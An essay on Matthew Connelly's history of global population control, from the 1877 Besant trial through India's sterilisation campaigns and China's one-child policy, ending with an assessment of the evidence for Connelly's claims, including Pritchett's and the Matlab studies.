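# Matthew Connelly's Fatal Misconception and what it implies for governing global catastrophe

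## What does Fatal Misconception argue, and what catastrophe did people fear?

*Fatal Misconception: The Struggle to Control World Population*, published by Harvard University Press in 2008, is Matthew Connelly's history of attempts since the 1870s to manage how many people there are, which of them have children and where they live. Connelly is a historian at Columbia University whose first book was about Algeria's war of independence. He is the youngest of eight children of Catholic parents and a supporter of reproductive rights, and he dedicated *Fatal Misconception* to his parents "for having so many children", as Lori Valigra reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Family planning gone awry*.

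The book opens in London on 18 June 1877, in the Court of Queen's Bench. Annie Besant, a 29-year-old freethinker and socialist, was on trial with her fellow campaigner Charles Bradlaugh for selling *Fruits of Philosophy*, a guide to contraception by the American doctor Charles Knowlton. Besant had wanted the trial. According to Michael Meyer's book extract *There's Some Spirit Left Yet* (History News Network), she and Bradlaugh founded a company to reprint the pamphlet, and she then told the police when they could find her in the shop. She conducted her own defence. *Reconceiving International History* (Manela, 2009) recounts that she told the court an England without contraception would fill up as China had, and that war, famine and disease would follow. The court convicted both defendants, but appeal judges later reversed the verdict because the indictment had not specified which words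 were indecent.

Besant made two arguments. She told the court that she stood there "as counsel for hundreds of the poor", who needed medical knowledge in words they could read. She also drew on Thomas Malthus, the English economist who held that population tends to outrun food and so must be checked. The checks could be "positive", such as famine and disease, or "preventive", such as late marriage. Besant added contraception to the preventive kind. Peart and Levy, in *Happiness, Progress and the "Vanity of the Philosopher"*, read the transcript as a plea to trust ordinary people with the decision. Connelly is interested in how the plea for choice and the warning of disaster diverged. He notes that in the same year famine struck India and China, and rioters attacked Chinese migrants in California.

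### Scope, sources and definitions

The narrative runs from 1877 to 1994, when governments meeting in Cairo renounced population targets. Connelly worked in more than 50 archives in seven countries, including the files of the International Planned Parenthood Federation, the Rockefeller and Ford foundations, the Vatican and the Catholic bishops of the United States, along with many private papers. Manela, a historian, thinks the chapters up to 1945 will be broadly familiar to American historians of the period, and that the original research is in the chapters on later decades. Those chapters reconstruct what Connelly calls the "population establishment": the foundations, demographers, aid agencies and private associations that promoted population control around the world.

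Connelly looked outside governments because, as he argued in *Seeing beyond the State* (2006), activists and scientists usually had to press population management on reluctant officials. Many scholars instead treat it as something states naturally do. His example is President Eisenhower, who told his National Security Council in 1958 that exploding populations were the most serious problem of poor countries. When a reporter later asked whether the United States should supply contraceptives, Eisenhower answered that he could imagine no subject less proper for a government.

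Connelly uses "population control" to mean organised attempts to manage the number, supposed quality and movement of people. These include immigration bans and compulsory sterilisation as well as campaigns for smaller families. He groups them because their supporters treated social problems as biological ones and thought that societies should reproduce by design, even if that meant controlling what people did with their own bodies. "Family planning" properly means services that let people choose whether and when to have children, but from the 1930s it was also a polite name for population control. In *Controlling Passions*, his own summary of the history, Connelly wrote that the slogan "left unspecified who would do the planning".

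The breadth of the first definition is open to dispute. *The Population Bomb*, a hostile review in First Things, objects that Connelly puts Catholic encouragement of large families in the same category as state force. Alison Bashford's history of the subject, as summarised in HfE Observatories' *Global Population*, dates concern about the size of the world's population to the aftermath of the First World War and links it to soil and food. Connelly's definition includes migration, so he starts some forty years earlier, in the 1870s, when the United States began to ban Asian immigrants. In his account, people worried about *which* groups were multiplying before they worried about the total number of people.

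### What people feared, and when

White settlers in California, Australia, Canada and South Africa were competing with Asian migrants for land and work. In 1878 a writer named M. J. Dee argued in the *North American Review* that centuries of overpopulation had produced Chinese workers able to live on wages that would starve a European, and that whites who had to compete with them would fail to reproduce. Francis Walker, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former superintendent of the US census, took up the argument. Theodore Roosevelt borrowed the idea of "race suicide" from the sociologist Edward Ross, and by 1908 he wanted every English-speaking country to exclude Asian immigrants. This account of Chinese migrants was wrong. Connelly points out that most of them travelled along established networks, and that they did not typically come from the poorest provinces.

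After 1918 the fear widened from wages and migrants to the decline of the West. Birth rates were falling among nearly all European peoples, and the war had killed many young men. Eugenicists, who hoped to breed better people by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others, believed that the fittest had died. In *The Rising Tide of Color* (1920) the American writer Lothrop Stoddard warned that the growth of other races threatened white supremacy, and his book had readers in German, French, Japanese and Hindi. More sober people also feared a version of this, including the British demographer A. M. Carr-Saunders, who expected unequal growth among nations and races to end in war unless shrinking populations received some international guarantee. Indian and Japanese writers replied that the real danger was a "white peril", because Europeans kept taking territory.

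Birth control was an awkward remedy for people who thought this way. According to a review of Connelly's book in The New York Review of Books, eugenists knew that white middle-class women were most likely to use it, so wider access might make the imbalance worse. The biologist Raymond Pearl and the geneticist Edward East concluded that the answer was to lower fertility among the poor everywhere. This allied them with Margaret Sanger, the American campaigner who had coined the term "birth control" in 1914 and who at first appealed to women's right to health and happiness.

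The rapid population growth that Stoddard had predicted in poor countries gathered pace after 1945. In 1948 Julian Huxley, the first head of the UN's cultural agency UNESCO, called for a world population policy, to be carried out by persuasion or compulsion. Some observers began to compare the "population explosion" with nuclear war. When John D. Rockefeller 3rd gathered leading American researchers at Williamsburg in 1952, they still worried about the eugenic quality of Western societies and the West's power relative to everyone else.

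During the Cold War, advocates of population control also feared that communists would exploit hunger. Hugh Moore, who had made his fortune from Dixie Cups, wrote that his interest in birth control lay in "the use which Communists make of hungry people". He co-founded the Population Crisis Committee, which told American officials that only population control could stop the communist advance. The International Planned Parenthood Federation had members in too many countries to make this argument itself, but according to Connelly it came to depend on the donations the argument attracted.

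The last fears in the sequence were famine and environmental collapse. Both were themes of William Vogt's *Road to Survival* (1948), but they reached a far larger public through *The Population Bomb* (1968). The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote it with his wife Anne, though the publisher insisted on a single name on the cover. According to Connelly, the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, commissioned the book, and Ehrlich spent four weeks on it.

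Early editions of Paul Ehrlich's The Population Bomb began, "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever emergency programmes were started, and that nothing could now prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. He could not see how India would feed 200 million more people by 1980, and wrote that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who expected the country to be self-sufficient in food by 1971. He also argued that population growth was straining every part of the natural world, and that the growth rate had to fall to zero or below. His predictions were unusually easy to check. Later editions moved the famines to "the 1970s and 1980s", and the 1971 edition dropped the forecast about Indian self-sufficiency.

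Near the end of *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich allowed that he might be wrong but maintained that his proposals would benefit humanity anyway. It is hard to accept that all of them would. He wanted to end food aid to countries he thought beyond saving, and he supported compulsory sterilisation for Indian men with three or more children. If the forecast was wrong, people would have been denied food or sterilised needlessly.

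### Why the alarm seemed reasonable

Little of the postwar alarm required bad faith, or even bad arithmetic. A population that grows by a fixed percentage each year compounds like money in a savings account. At 2% a year, close to the world's rate in the late 1960s, it multiplies by 1.02 every year, and it has doubled after *t* years when

1.02^*t* = 2, so *t* = ln 2 / ln 1.02 ≈ 0.693 / 0.0198 ≈ 35 years.

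Dividing 70 by a population's annual percentage growth rate gives roughly the number of years it takes to double. At 1% it doubles in about 70 years, and at 3% in a little over 23. The effect over a century startles people, since 2% growth produces three doublings in 105 years, or eight times as many people. Ehrlich's readers had lived through part of such a curve, as the world's population grew from about 2 billion in 1930 to nearly 4 billion some forty years later.

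The growth came from a mostly welcome change, a fall in death rates. A country with 45 births and 40 deaths a year for every 1,000 people grows by 0.5% a year and doubles its population in about 139 years. If better food, clean water and vaccines cut deaths to 25 per 1,000 while births stay the same, growth rises to 2% a year and the doubling time falls to 35 years.

Demographers also describe births by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at a given year's birth rates. Suppose the rate is six. If two of the six children live to become parents, the population holds steady. If four do, each generation is twice the size of the last, even though women bear no more children than before.

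Annie Besant's pamphlet *The Law of Population* (in NZETC's *The Pamphlet Collection of Sir Robert Stout*) used India and Ireland as warnings about population growth. She argued that British rule had removed war and pestilence from India without lowering births, and that the resulting famine had already killed more than 500,000 people in one province. She also quoted an economist's projection that the population of England and Wales, which had doubled from 10 million to 20 million between 1810 and 1860, would reach 80 million by 1960 if it kept growing at the same pace. The 1961 census counted about 46 million.

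The multiplication in that projection is correct, but the projection fails because it assumes that the growth rate will hold. Births can fall as well as deaths, only later, and a formula with a constant rate ignores that. Predicting famine requires a further assumption about food, and Ehrlich supposed that the world was already near its limit. In the 1950s and 1960s nobody could be sure when births would fall in the poorest countries, or how far. But people had credible figures for the first time, because new censuses let UN demographers estimate the population of the whole world. Connelly observes that the demographers' projections only extrapolated present trends, and that they made headlines once people read them as predictions.

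The fear also rested on two different arguments. An article in Big Think distinguishes Malthusians, who compared the world's population with the number of people the planet could support, from demographers, who thought rapid population growth would stop poor countries from developing. A politician who doubted one argument could still conclude from the other that something had to be done.

If falling death rates drove population growth, saving lives looked like part of the problem. Vogt reproached doctors for thinking it their duty "to keep alive as many people as possible". *Testing Biopolitics against World*, a review essay in La Vie des idées, cites this line as one instance of a recurrent idea.

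### Connelly's thesis

Connelly does not dispute the population growth. The fatal misconception of his title was "to think one could know other people's interests better than they knew it ...". In New Matilda's *population games* (2008), he also described the mistake as supposing that one can control people "as though they were populations". He said in the same interview that populations are always out of control because their size depends on what millions of couples decide. Anyone who wants to guarantee a particular population size has to override those decisions, as China did with its one-child policy. He wants governments to provide contraception and safe abortion because it is right to do so, whatever happens to the birth rate.

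Connelly's thesis is also political. In a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *Fatal Misconception* (2008), he writes that international and private organisations "created new forms of unaccountable power". By this he means power over people who cannot vote out, sue or otherwise check those who hold it. In his account, these organisations held power over populations, whereas empires had ruled territory.

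Manela finds the book's conclusion perhaps too neat, because it passes over conflicts between what suits an individual and what suits a society. This is a serious objection, since a Malthusian can grant that a couple knows a sixth child is good for them and still say that the neighbours will go hungry. Connelly's sentence is a direct reply to people who claimed to know what was best for the poor, but a weaker one to people who claimed to know what was best for everyone.

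Connelly also asks readers to show the movement's members some empathy and to remember the period in which they worked. This mildly surprised Manela, given how critical the book is. The members believed they faced an unprecedented crisis and were fighting poverty and saving the planet.

### Why people who study existential risk read this history

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The famines Ehrlich predicted would have been a global catastrophe, but humanity could probably have recovered, so they fit this definition only loosely.

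The population movement's reasoning resembles that of people who work on existential risk. Huxley spoke of "the future of the human species as a whole", and Connelly's *To Inherit the Earth* (2006) traces how the idea that population problems affected everyone and demanded a united response fed criticism of state sovereignty. People who work on existential risk likewise speak for all of humanity, including those not yet born, and ask for action on forecasts that nobody can check in time. In the population movement, they have a case of people who reasoned this way and obtained money and influence, and whose files a historian has since read. In 2008 Connelly told New Matilda that his next book would be about prediction and the way governments "use the future as evidence". In 2023 he became director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

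## How did fear of overpopulation become coercive policy?

In the late 1940s, the people most frightened by population growth had no government's support. Julian Huxley proposed a world population policy, but this led only to an uncontroversial meeting of experts. Brock Chisholm, the first head of the World Health Organization, then suggested that his agency might support family planning, but he gave way in 1952 after delegates from Ireland, Italy and other Catholic countries hinted that they would withdraw. Connelly recounts that when governments later asked the agency for help with birth control, officials replied that it was outside their mandate. According to Manela, Communist and Arab governments also opposed a UN population policy, as did the United States, which feared critics at home and abroad.

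Governments could veto a UN programme but had no such power over private bodies, and the advocates of population control soon turned to those.

### A network outside the United Nations

In June 1952, demographers met officers of the Rockefeller Foundation at an invitation-only conference in Williamsburg. The meeting led to the Population Council, which spent Rockefeller and Ford Foundation money on research and training. That same year, Margaret Sanger became the first president of the International Planned Parenthood Federation (IPPF). Its London office sent advice and money to national family planning associations, some of which worked under threat of prosecution. The Pathfinder Fund thought the IPPF was too cautious and founded its own associations.

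These organisations were at the centre of the population establishment. They were formally independent, but the same people sat on several boards and could steer them all in one direction. Connelly considers this a deliberate strategy. At a planning meeting in 1956, the demographer Frank Lorimer argued against funding propaganda. Frederick Osborn, soon to be president of the Population Council, replied that the cause needed "action groups" too.

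The arrangement also meant that nobody had to answer for what others did. Osborn expected some countries to rely on abortion and sterilisation, and thought the movement must be ready to accept that. C. P. Blacker, the IPPF's administrative chairman, believed that some governments might need "compulsory measures". The movement's leaders could say in one setting that every country should decide for itself, and in another that family planning was a human right. They had not settled which principle should take precedence if a government overrode its citizens.

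### Training the advisers

Until about 1950, most demographers expected birth rates to fall as countries developed and thought birth control clinics would make little difference. According to The New York Review of Books, they then came to believe that birth control had to come first and development would follow.

The Population Council funded research centres in India and Chile and paid for people from poor countries to study demography, many of them at Princeton under Frank Notestein. This gave population control local supporters. During the 1960s, one government after another joined the campaign in much the same way. Doctors and civic leaders founded a family planning association, often with help from the IPPF or the Pathfinder Fund, and publicised high fertility as a problem. The Population Council obtained an official invitation to send an advisory mission, which proposed a national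 programme and promised that foreign money was available. Once the government agreed, the movement could cite the decision as evidence that population control had broad support.

A government in this position had few independent sources of advice, since the people who raised the alarm also recommended the remedy and helped to run it. Seventeen Ford Foundation consultants worked on long-term contracts in India's programme. In 1966 Ford spent $26.3 million on population work, about as much as the combined family planning budgets of India, Pakistan and six other countries. Foreign advisers also pressed for family planning agencies that controlled their own staff and budgets and answered directly to the national leader; health ministries had been reluctant to give up money and people. In Bangladesh, South Korea, Tunisia and several other countries, donors eventually supplied two-thirds or more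 of the family planning budget, and Connelly thinks this divided the loyalties of the officials who spent it. Kevin McQuillan, a demographer who found much of *Fatal Misconception* unfair to his profession, conceded in *Canadian Studies in Population* that demographers were often complicit in aggressive, target-driven programmes.

### American money and pressure

In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson received a study by Stephen Enke, an economist at the Rand Corporation, that purported to show that paying poor people to accept sterilisation or an intrauterine device (IUD) would do 250 times as much for economic development as other aid. Connelly writes that the study convinced Johnson to withhold food aid from India, even though famine threatened. When an adviser suggested more relief before a visit by Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, Johnson refused to "piss away foreign aid" on countries that neglected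 their population problems. India, which already had a population programme, agreed to start paying people who accepted sterilisation or an IUD.

Ravi Gulhati's *India's Population Policy* (1977), which he wrote in a personal capacity while on the World Bank's staff, dates the first payments to 1958, in Tamil Nadu, so Johnson did not introduce the idea to India. The national government adopted the payments in 1966 and set aside a fifth of the family planning budget for them.

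American funding grew more slowly than American pressure. In 1966 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) spent $3.5 million on population. The following year William Draper, a general who chaired the Population Crisis Committee and also represented the IPPF, persuaded allies in Congress to reserve a growing part of the aid budget for population programs. By 1969 that part had reached $50 million, which the head of USAID complained he could not spend, and two years later Congress doubled it. Other donors also had trouble spending their money. A Norwegian official recalled travelling with "tens of millions of kroner in my pockets" and having to find a use for them.

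Reimert Ravenholt, who ran USAID's population office, passed well over half of his money to private and international organisations. In 1968 Draper was alarmed to discover that 90% of the IPPF's funds came from the United States, which exposed it to the charge of being a front. The new UN Fund for Population Activities was a more acceptable channel for American money. Its first director, Rafael Salas, did not submit its principles to the UN's Economic and Social Council because he feared that governments opposed to population control would restrict him. According to Connelly, the fund then operated without effective oversight while its budget doubled and doubled again. In 1972 Philippe de Seynes, a senior UN official, warned that Draper and other private individuals were too closely involved in running UN population policy. Later that year, the General Assembly made the fund answer to member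 governments.

Ravenholt preferred "national inundation", which meant making contraceptives so easy to get that more people would use them. This did not require coercion, and The New York Review of Books points out that most family planning programmes were not coercive. But donors who had promised to avert a disaster wanted evidence of progress. Ravenholt's representative in Manila wrote that the only terms that ultimately mattered were "births averted".

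### Why planners preferred the IUD and sterilisation

Nobody can observe an averted birth, so planners had to count something else. They could count packets of pills or condoms, but a woman might take the pills home and never swallow them. IUDs and sterilisations suited planners better because a health worker performed a single procedure on a known date, and it prevented pregnancy for years without any further decision by the user. Each person who had one was counted as an "acceptor". Programmes were supposed to offer a choice of methods, but administrators pushed the two they could be sure of. By 1977 the governments of India, Bangladesh, Egypt and four other countries were paying family planning staff according to the number of IUDs inserted.

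The tally did not record what happened to women afterwards. In 1971 a government study in the Indian state of Maharashtra found that almost 58% of women had pain after receiving an IUD and that 43% had severe and excessive bleeding. The Population Council had sent India large shipments of unsterile IUDs with too few inserters. American Peace Corps volunteers in Bihar saw workers wipe the inserter on their saris between patients. When the volunteers reported this, Ford Foundation consultants told them to concentrate on the targets. Indian women began to refuse IUDs, and programmes then met their quotas by urging people to be sterilised.

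Measuring success this way also made other health care look like a distraction. Robert McNamara, president of the World Bank, said in 1969 that the bank would finance health care only if it was strictly related to population control, because health facilities usually lowered the death rate. Yet many villagers wanted large families because so many children died and parents had no other security in old age.

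Some experts considered birth control methods that would not require consent. A 1967 Ford Foundation report described a hypothetical scheme in which an aeroplane would spray India with a contraceptive mist once a year, with an antidote available on prescription. Bernard Berelson, president of the Population Council, wanted research on a "mass involuntary method", though he doubted that coercion would be ethical or effective. The research produced nothing a government could use, and in practice the movement relied on targets and payments.

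### How a target reached an Indian villager

Mobile vasectomy camps in India performed 158,000 sterilisations in 1962. In 1966 the government set the aim of cutting the birth rate from about 40 per 1,000 people to 25 by 1975–76. Gulhati describes how officials in Delhi used a series of mechanical calculations to turn this aim into annual targets for each state and each contraceptive method. States divided their targets among districts, which divided them among health centres serving about 100,000 people each. The centres passed them to smaller village posts and finally to individual workers. Very little information came back up, and some centres kept such poor records that nobody could have calculated a realistic target from them.

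A worker who missed the quota could lose wages or be dismissed. Villagers learned where to get a contraceptive but often heard nothing about its side effects. Tax officials and the staff who controlled farm credit became increasingly important as recruiters because they had more power over villagers than health workers did. This seems to me the point where persuasion most plainly became pressure, since a villager could ignore advice about family size more easily than he could ignore an official who could refuse him a loan.

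The other instrument was money. In 1968 a man received between 10 and 30 rupees for a vasectomy, depending on the state. Mass camps at Ernakulam in Kerala later paid 86 and then 114, and about 100 became standard in some states. The poorest rural households spent at most 11 rupees a head each month, so 100 rupees would keep one person for nine months. These amounts do not fit the claim in The New York Review of Books that people received nearly three times the average annual wage. Connelly notes that the number of people who accepted the offer rose and fell with the payments, and shot up when famine threatened. It is debatable whether that counts as coercion, but hunger was clearly part of the inducement.

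Targets and payments also produced false results. In one district of Uttar Pradesh, official records for 1966 listed 14% of vasectomised men as over 50, but a researcher who checked on the spot found that 49% were. Many of these men were unlikely to have had more children, but each operation counted in full.

In 1971 the state of Gujarat sterilised 223,060 people in sixty days, which an official called a world record. A committee of the Parliament of India (1972) tabulated that year's mass sterilisation camps by place, period, target, results and expenditure. Manela quotes an alarmed report from the International Planned Parenthood Federation (IPPF) that India was "going wild" on the camps, and its advice to halt support for the programme.

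### The Emergency

In June 1975 Indira Gandhi, facing mass demonstrations, suspended civil liberties and began imprisoning opponents, eventually more than 100,000 of them. Her son Sanjay, who held no formal office, took charge of population control. He drove the programme much harder, but both it and the use of coercion predated him, as Indian History Collective's *The Emergency Package* points out. The cabinet first considered compulsory sterilisation in 1967, for parents of more than three children, according to The Christian Science Monitor. *Fatal Misconception* presents the campaign as the culmination of population control, while *Storming the Citadels of Poverty* (2014), a study of the official inquiry's archive, stresses that the government meant it as a technocratic fix for poverty.

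A national policy of April 1976 raised payments to as much as 150 rupees and tied 8% of central aid to the states to their family planning results. It ruled out nationwide compulsory sterilisation "at least for the time being", on the ground that India had too few doctors and administrators, but let individual states require it. Maharashtra's legislature passed a compulsory sterilisation bill that August, but it did not become law because the president never gave his assent.

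Officials could compel people without such a law by making sterilisation a condition for land, irrigation water, electricity, rickshaw licences and medical care. In Delhi, where Sanjay Gandhi was clearing slums, people who had lost their homes could not build new ones elsewhere unless they agreed to sterilisation. In several towns, police and soldiers fired on crowds to keep the sterilisation camps running.

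The best available count comes from the Shah Commission, which investigated the Emergency after it ended. India's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025) reproduces its figures for every state, including these:

| | Target, 1975–76 | Sterilisations, 1975–76 | Target, 1976–77 | Sterilisations, 1976–77 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All India | 2,485,000 | 2,624,755 | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 |
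| Delhi | 11,200 | 22,510 | 29,000 | 138,517 |
| Haryana | 74,300 | 57,942 | 52,000 | 222,000 |
| Madhya Pradesh | 163,800 | 112,000 | 267,500 | 1,001,000 |
| Kerala | 148,400 | 156,622 | 222,500 | 206,600 |

The state figures for 1976–77 add up to the national total, although Karnataka's stop a month early. *Male sterilization and violence*, a 2026 paper on the campaign's later effects, gives 8.3 million sterilizations, 6.2 million of them vasectomies. The official record therefore supports a figure of a little over eight million. That record may be inflated, since officials had strong reason to exaggerate, and Gulhati wondered in 1977 whether all of the increase was real.

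The commission also received 548 complaints that unmarried people had been sterilised, and reports of 1,774 deaths linked to the operations. Connelly places those deaths in the campaign's peak year, whereas the ministry's figure covers the whole Emergency. If they all occurred in 1976–77, about one operation in 4,600 was fatal. The true death toll could be higher, because the commission could count only the deaths reported to it.

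Foreign donors knew much of this. A Swedish official acknowledged that stories of young, unmarried men being dragged to sterilisation centres were true "in far too many cases". He advised against compulsion but recommended "civilized and gentle pressure". McNamara flew to Delhi to offer his support and wrote that India was at last addressing its population problem. The World Bank, Sweden and the IPPF decided to increase their funding, five years after the IPPF's warning about the camps. Gulhati thought the distinction between civilised pressure and coercion no longer mattered in practice, because citizens had little recourse to the courts when officials acted arbitrarily.

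### China's one-child policy

China began its one-child policy at the end of the 1970s, just as the international movement was weakening. Whatever influence foreigners had on the policy, its methods went further than India's. In 1981, Chinese and American newspapers described vehicles full of wailing women, some reportedly in handcuffs, on their way to hospitals in Guangdong for abortions.

In 1983 the Chinese government made such practices general rules. The rules, as quoted in the New York Review of Books, required women with one child to have a tamper-resistant steel IUD, couples with two or more children to be sterilised, and doctors to abort every unauthorised pregnancy. Chinese health statistics for that year record about 21 million sterilisations, 18 million IUD insertions and 14 million abortions. China sterilised about two and a half times as many people that year as India had in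 one year at the height of the Emergency. Some of the people counted in the Chinese figures will have wanted the procedure, but the totals do not show how many.

The IPPF and the UN population fund continued to support China's Family Planning Association. The association was nominally non-governmental, but some of its senior officials also worked for the government.

### What stopped the movement

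The movement's leaders hoped that the 1974 World Population Conference in Bucharest would endorse a global strategy and targets for aid. Instead, a coalition of governments insisted that "development is the best contraceptive" and weakened an already cautious plan. Feminists there argued that family planning programmes marginalised women and should be part of a wider effort to improve their lives. Manela repeats the book's description of the conference as the movement's "Waterloo", but observes that India's programme entered its most violent stage afterwards.

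Indira Gandhi called an election for March 1977, and voters removed her Congress Party from power for the first time in thirty years. The party lost 141 of 142 seats in the states where sterilisations had risen most. People were also voting on censorship, arrests and corruption, so sterilisation alone does not explain the result, but the new government rejected compulsion and renamed the programme "family welfare". China's citizens had no comparable way to remove the people responsible for coercion there.

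Over the next decade the movement lost support from two directions. Women who wanted reproductive rights rather than population targets gained influence within its organisations, and in 1987 Nafis Sadik succeeded Salas at the UN fund with a broader programme for women's health. Religious conservatives wanted to restrict abortion and in some cases contraception. The Vatican campaigned against population control alongside conservative Muslims and revolutionaries from poor countries. In 1984 the Chinese abuses gave President Ronald Reagan grounds to cut off American money to the IPPF and the UN fund, and he threatened to do the same to any organisation that helped make even voluntary abortion available.

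At the UN population conference in Cairo in 1994, 162 states rejected population targets and the rewards and penalties used to meet them. They committed instead to reproductive rights, education for women and health care for mothers and infants. Two months later Republicans won control of the US Congress, and soon cut USAID's family planning budget by 35%. This left less money for the voluntary services that governments had just made their goal.

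*The elimination of contraceptive acceptor targets and the evolution of population policy* (2002) records that in 1996 India announced the end of its numerical targets for how many people should accept contraception. But local practice changed less than national policy. In Human Rights Watch's *India target driven sterilization harming women* (2012), rights groups reported that central and state governments were still pursuing numerical targets, especially for the sterilisation of women.

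## Does the evidence support Connelly's account?

Indian officials were still pursuing sterilisation targets years after the international movement had renounced them in Cairo. This casts some doubt on how much of the earlier coercion foreign organisations caused. Erez Manela, who admired much of *Fatal Misconception*, thought Connelly had overstated their role.

### Foreign organisations and national governments

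Manela accepts that the big national programmes took ideas, technical help and money from abroad, but he argues that the leaders who ran them mainly wanted to shape the size and character of their own nations. The timing of India's programme supports him. India put family planning in its first five-year plan in 1952, when the population establishment was only beginning to form, and the Emergency came after the movement's defeat at Bucharest. China launched the most coercive programme of all with few foreign connections.

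Governments could also say no. Many leaders in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa resisted, and some accused Western family planners of plotting racial genocide. But Pakistan's president, Ayub Khan, was enthusiastic about the IUDs that the demographer Frank Notestein showed him.

The Chinese case is less clear-cut than the dates suggest. In *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (2003), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traced the policy's core ideas to Western science. Her *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) focuses on Song Jian, a leading missile scientist. Between 1978 and 1980, Song adapted work by the Club of Rome, a Western group known for computer simulations in which growth ended in collapse. He used it to redefine China's population problem, and persuaded the country's leaders that limiting nearly everyone to one child was the scientific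 solution. In *Just One Child*, Greenhalgh describes a handful of aerospace engineers hijacking population policy.

The idea came partly from the West, but Chinese engineers sought it out, and Greenhalgh thinks they altered it arbitrarily. Her finding supports Connelly if he is claiming that a shared view of a population emergency spread across borders. It gives little support to the stronger claim that the population establishment was responsible for what China did.

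Connelly seems to have settled on the weaker version. He answered his critics in "All Biopolitics is Global" (*History and Technology*, 2010). Ngai (2015), in a student's *Book Review*, quotes him from it as arguing that Indian and Chinese policies were "at least partly inspired and often justified by international sentiments". Ngai was unconvinced, and pointed out that China had population policies in 1970, seven years before the IPPF's first visit.

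Connelly defines "imperialism" as the pursuit of unaccountable power. Manela doubts that so broad a definition is useful. He also notes that pursuing such power is different from having it, and that after independence national officials made the final decisions.

Connelly's argument about accountability is well supported. A woman in Bihar with an infected IUD had no practical way to hold the Population Council responsible. His argument about empire is weaker, because an empire can give orders, whereas foundations had to persuade or pay. Lyndon Johnson came closest to giving orders when he held back food from India, but he was an elected head of government.

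The definition also covers people it should not. Connelly treats Sanjay Gandhi as the perfect leader for a population control campaign because he "answered to no one". But Gandhi was an Indian coercing other Indians, which is usually called dictatorship. Later historians have kept the more useful part of the argument. *Population Control in Cold War Asia*, an introduction to newer research, credits Connelly and Alison Bashford with describing a transnational movement that a history of separate nation-states could not explain.

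### Whether the programmes lowered fertility

Connelly also argues that population control did not do what its supporters said it would. According to C-Fam's *New Book Cites US and UN-Manufactured Scares over Population Growth*, his book shows that fertility in developing countries fell between 1950 and 2000 whether or not they received population assistance. He concludes that "the emancipation of women, not population control" has remade humanity.

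An early trial gave the planners reason for doubt. In the 1950s, researchers backed by the Rockefeller Foundation and Harvard's school of public health questioned 8,000 villagers in Khanna, India, visited them monthly and gave them contraceptives. They also monitored a second group that received none. After five years, the women given contraceptives had the higher birth rate, according to Nicholas Kristof's review of the book in The New York Times.

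The best-known statistical case against the programmes came from Lant Pritchett, a World Bank economist. In *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies* (1994), he asked why women in some countries had six or seven children while women in others had two or three. The women with larger families might have lacked contraceptives, or they might have wanted more children.

He used household surveys to calculate desired fertility, leaving out births beyond the family size each woman said she wanted, and compared it with the actual total fertility rate in 57 countries. Differences in desired fertility accounted for 92% of the variation in actual fertility, and each additional desired child was associated with about 0.93 additional births. In Cameroon in 1978, women had 6.4 children and wanted 6.1. In Sri Lanka in 1987, they had 2.6 and wanted 2.2.

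A mother of six who is asked how many children she wanted may not admit that two of them were unplanned. To get around this, Pritchett used a question about whether women wanted more children in the future. He predicted desired fertility from the shares of women with two, four and six children who wanted no more, then reran the comparison with the predicted figures. The result was almost the same, at 0.91 births per desired child.

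Pritchett also compared changes over time in 17 countries with two surveys. Actual fertility fell by an average of 1.08 births, while desired fertility fell by 1.32. If better access to contraceptives had driven the decline, the gap between actual and desired fertility should have narrowed, but it widened in 11 of the 17 countries. He concluded that family planning programmes explained at most 5% of the differences in fertility between countries.

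The strongest evidence against Connelly's account comes from an experiment in Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh. From October 1977, half the villages received intensive family planning services and the rest had only the usual government ones. In the villages with intensive services, trained local women, usually married and using contraception themselves, visited every married woman of childbearing age every two weeks and offered pills, condoms, IUDs and injections. Contraceptive use there rose from 7% to 33% within 18 months. By 1980 the total fertility rate was 5.1 births per woman in those villages and 6.7 in the comparison villages, and the gap lasted.

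Pritchett accepts the result but denies that it refutes his argument. Most women in Matlab observed purdah, which restricted their movements outside the home, so the visits spared them the travel and much of the social difficulty of going out, as well as the price. He called this "much cheaper than free". The programme spent about $180 for each birth it averted, or 120% of Bangladesh's annual income per head. Relative to income, its core services alone cost 35 times the average public spending per married woman in ten Asian countries.

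He then worked out how strongly fertility responds to effort. Suppose the women of Matlab received between 2.5 and 5 times the usual level of service, an increase of 150% to 400%. Fertility fell by about 25%, so the elasticity, meaning the percentage change in fertility for each 1% change in effort, lies between

−25 / 150 ≈ −0.17 and −25 / 400 ≈ −0.06.

If we take −0.1 as a round figure, doubling spending would lower fertility by 10%, or half a birth per woman where women have five children. That effect is modest but not negligible. Pritchett's other rough estimate, based on the cost of each birth averted in Matlab, is that doubling spending across the developing world would cut the birth rate only from 30 per 1,000 people to 29, a much smaller effect. Neither estimate is precise enough to settle whether the programmes were worth the money.

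Knowles, Akin and Guilkey (1994), in *The Impact of Population Policies*, agreed with Pritchett that social and economic change was very important but rejected his conclusion that programme effects were small. According to the Guttmacher Institute, John Bongaarts of the Population Council used surveys from 18 countries in the late 1980s to study the same question. He found that the extent to which women carried out their preferences through contraception varied with the level of fertility, so preferences alone could not fully explain fertility. According to C-Fam's *Forming a family is not like playing blackjack*, a later update by Günther and Harttgen mostly supported Pritchett but found that women in sub-Saharan Africa were less able than others to have the number of children they wanted.

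A more basic problem is that Pritchett takes desired fertility as given. Many programmes used posters, films and broadcasts to tell people that small families were happier. If a campaign persuaded a woman to want three children instead of six, his method would attribute the resulting drop in births to her desires, not to the campaign.

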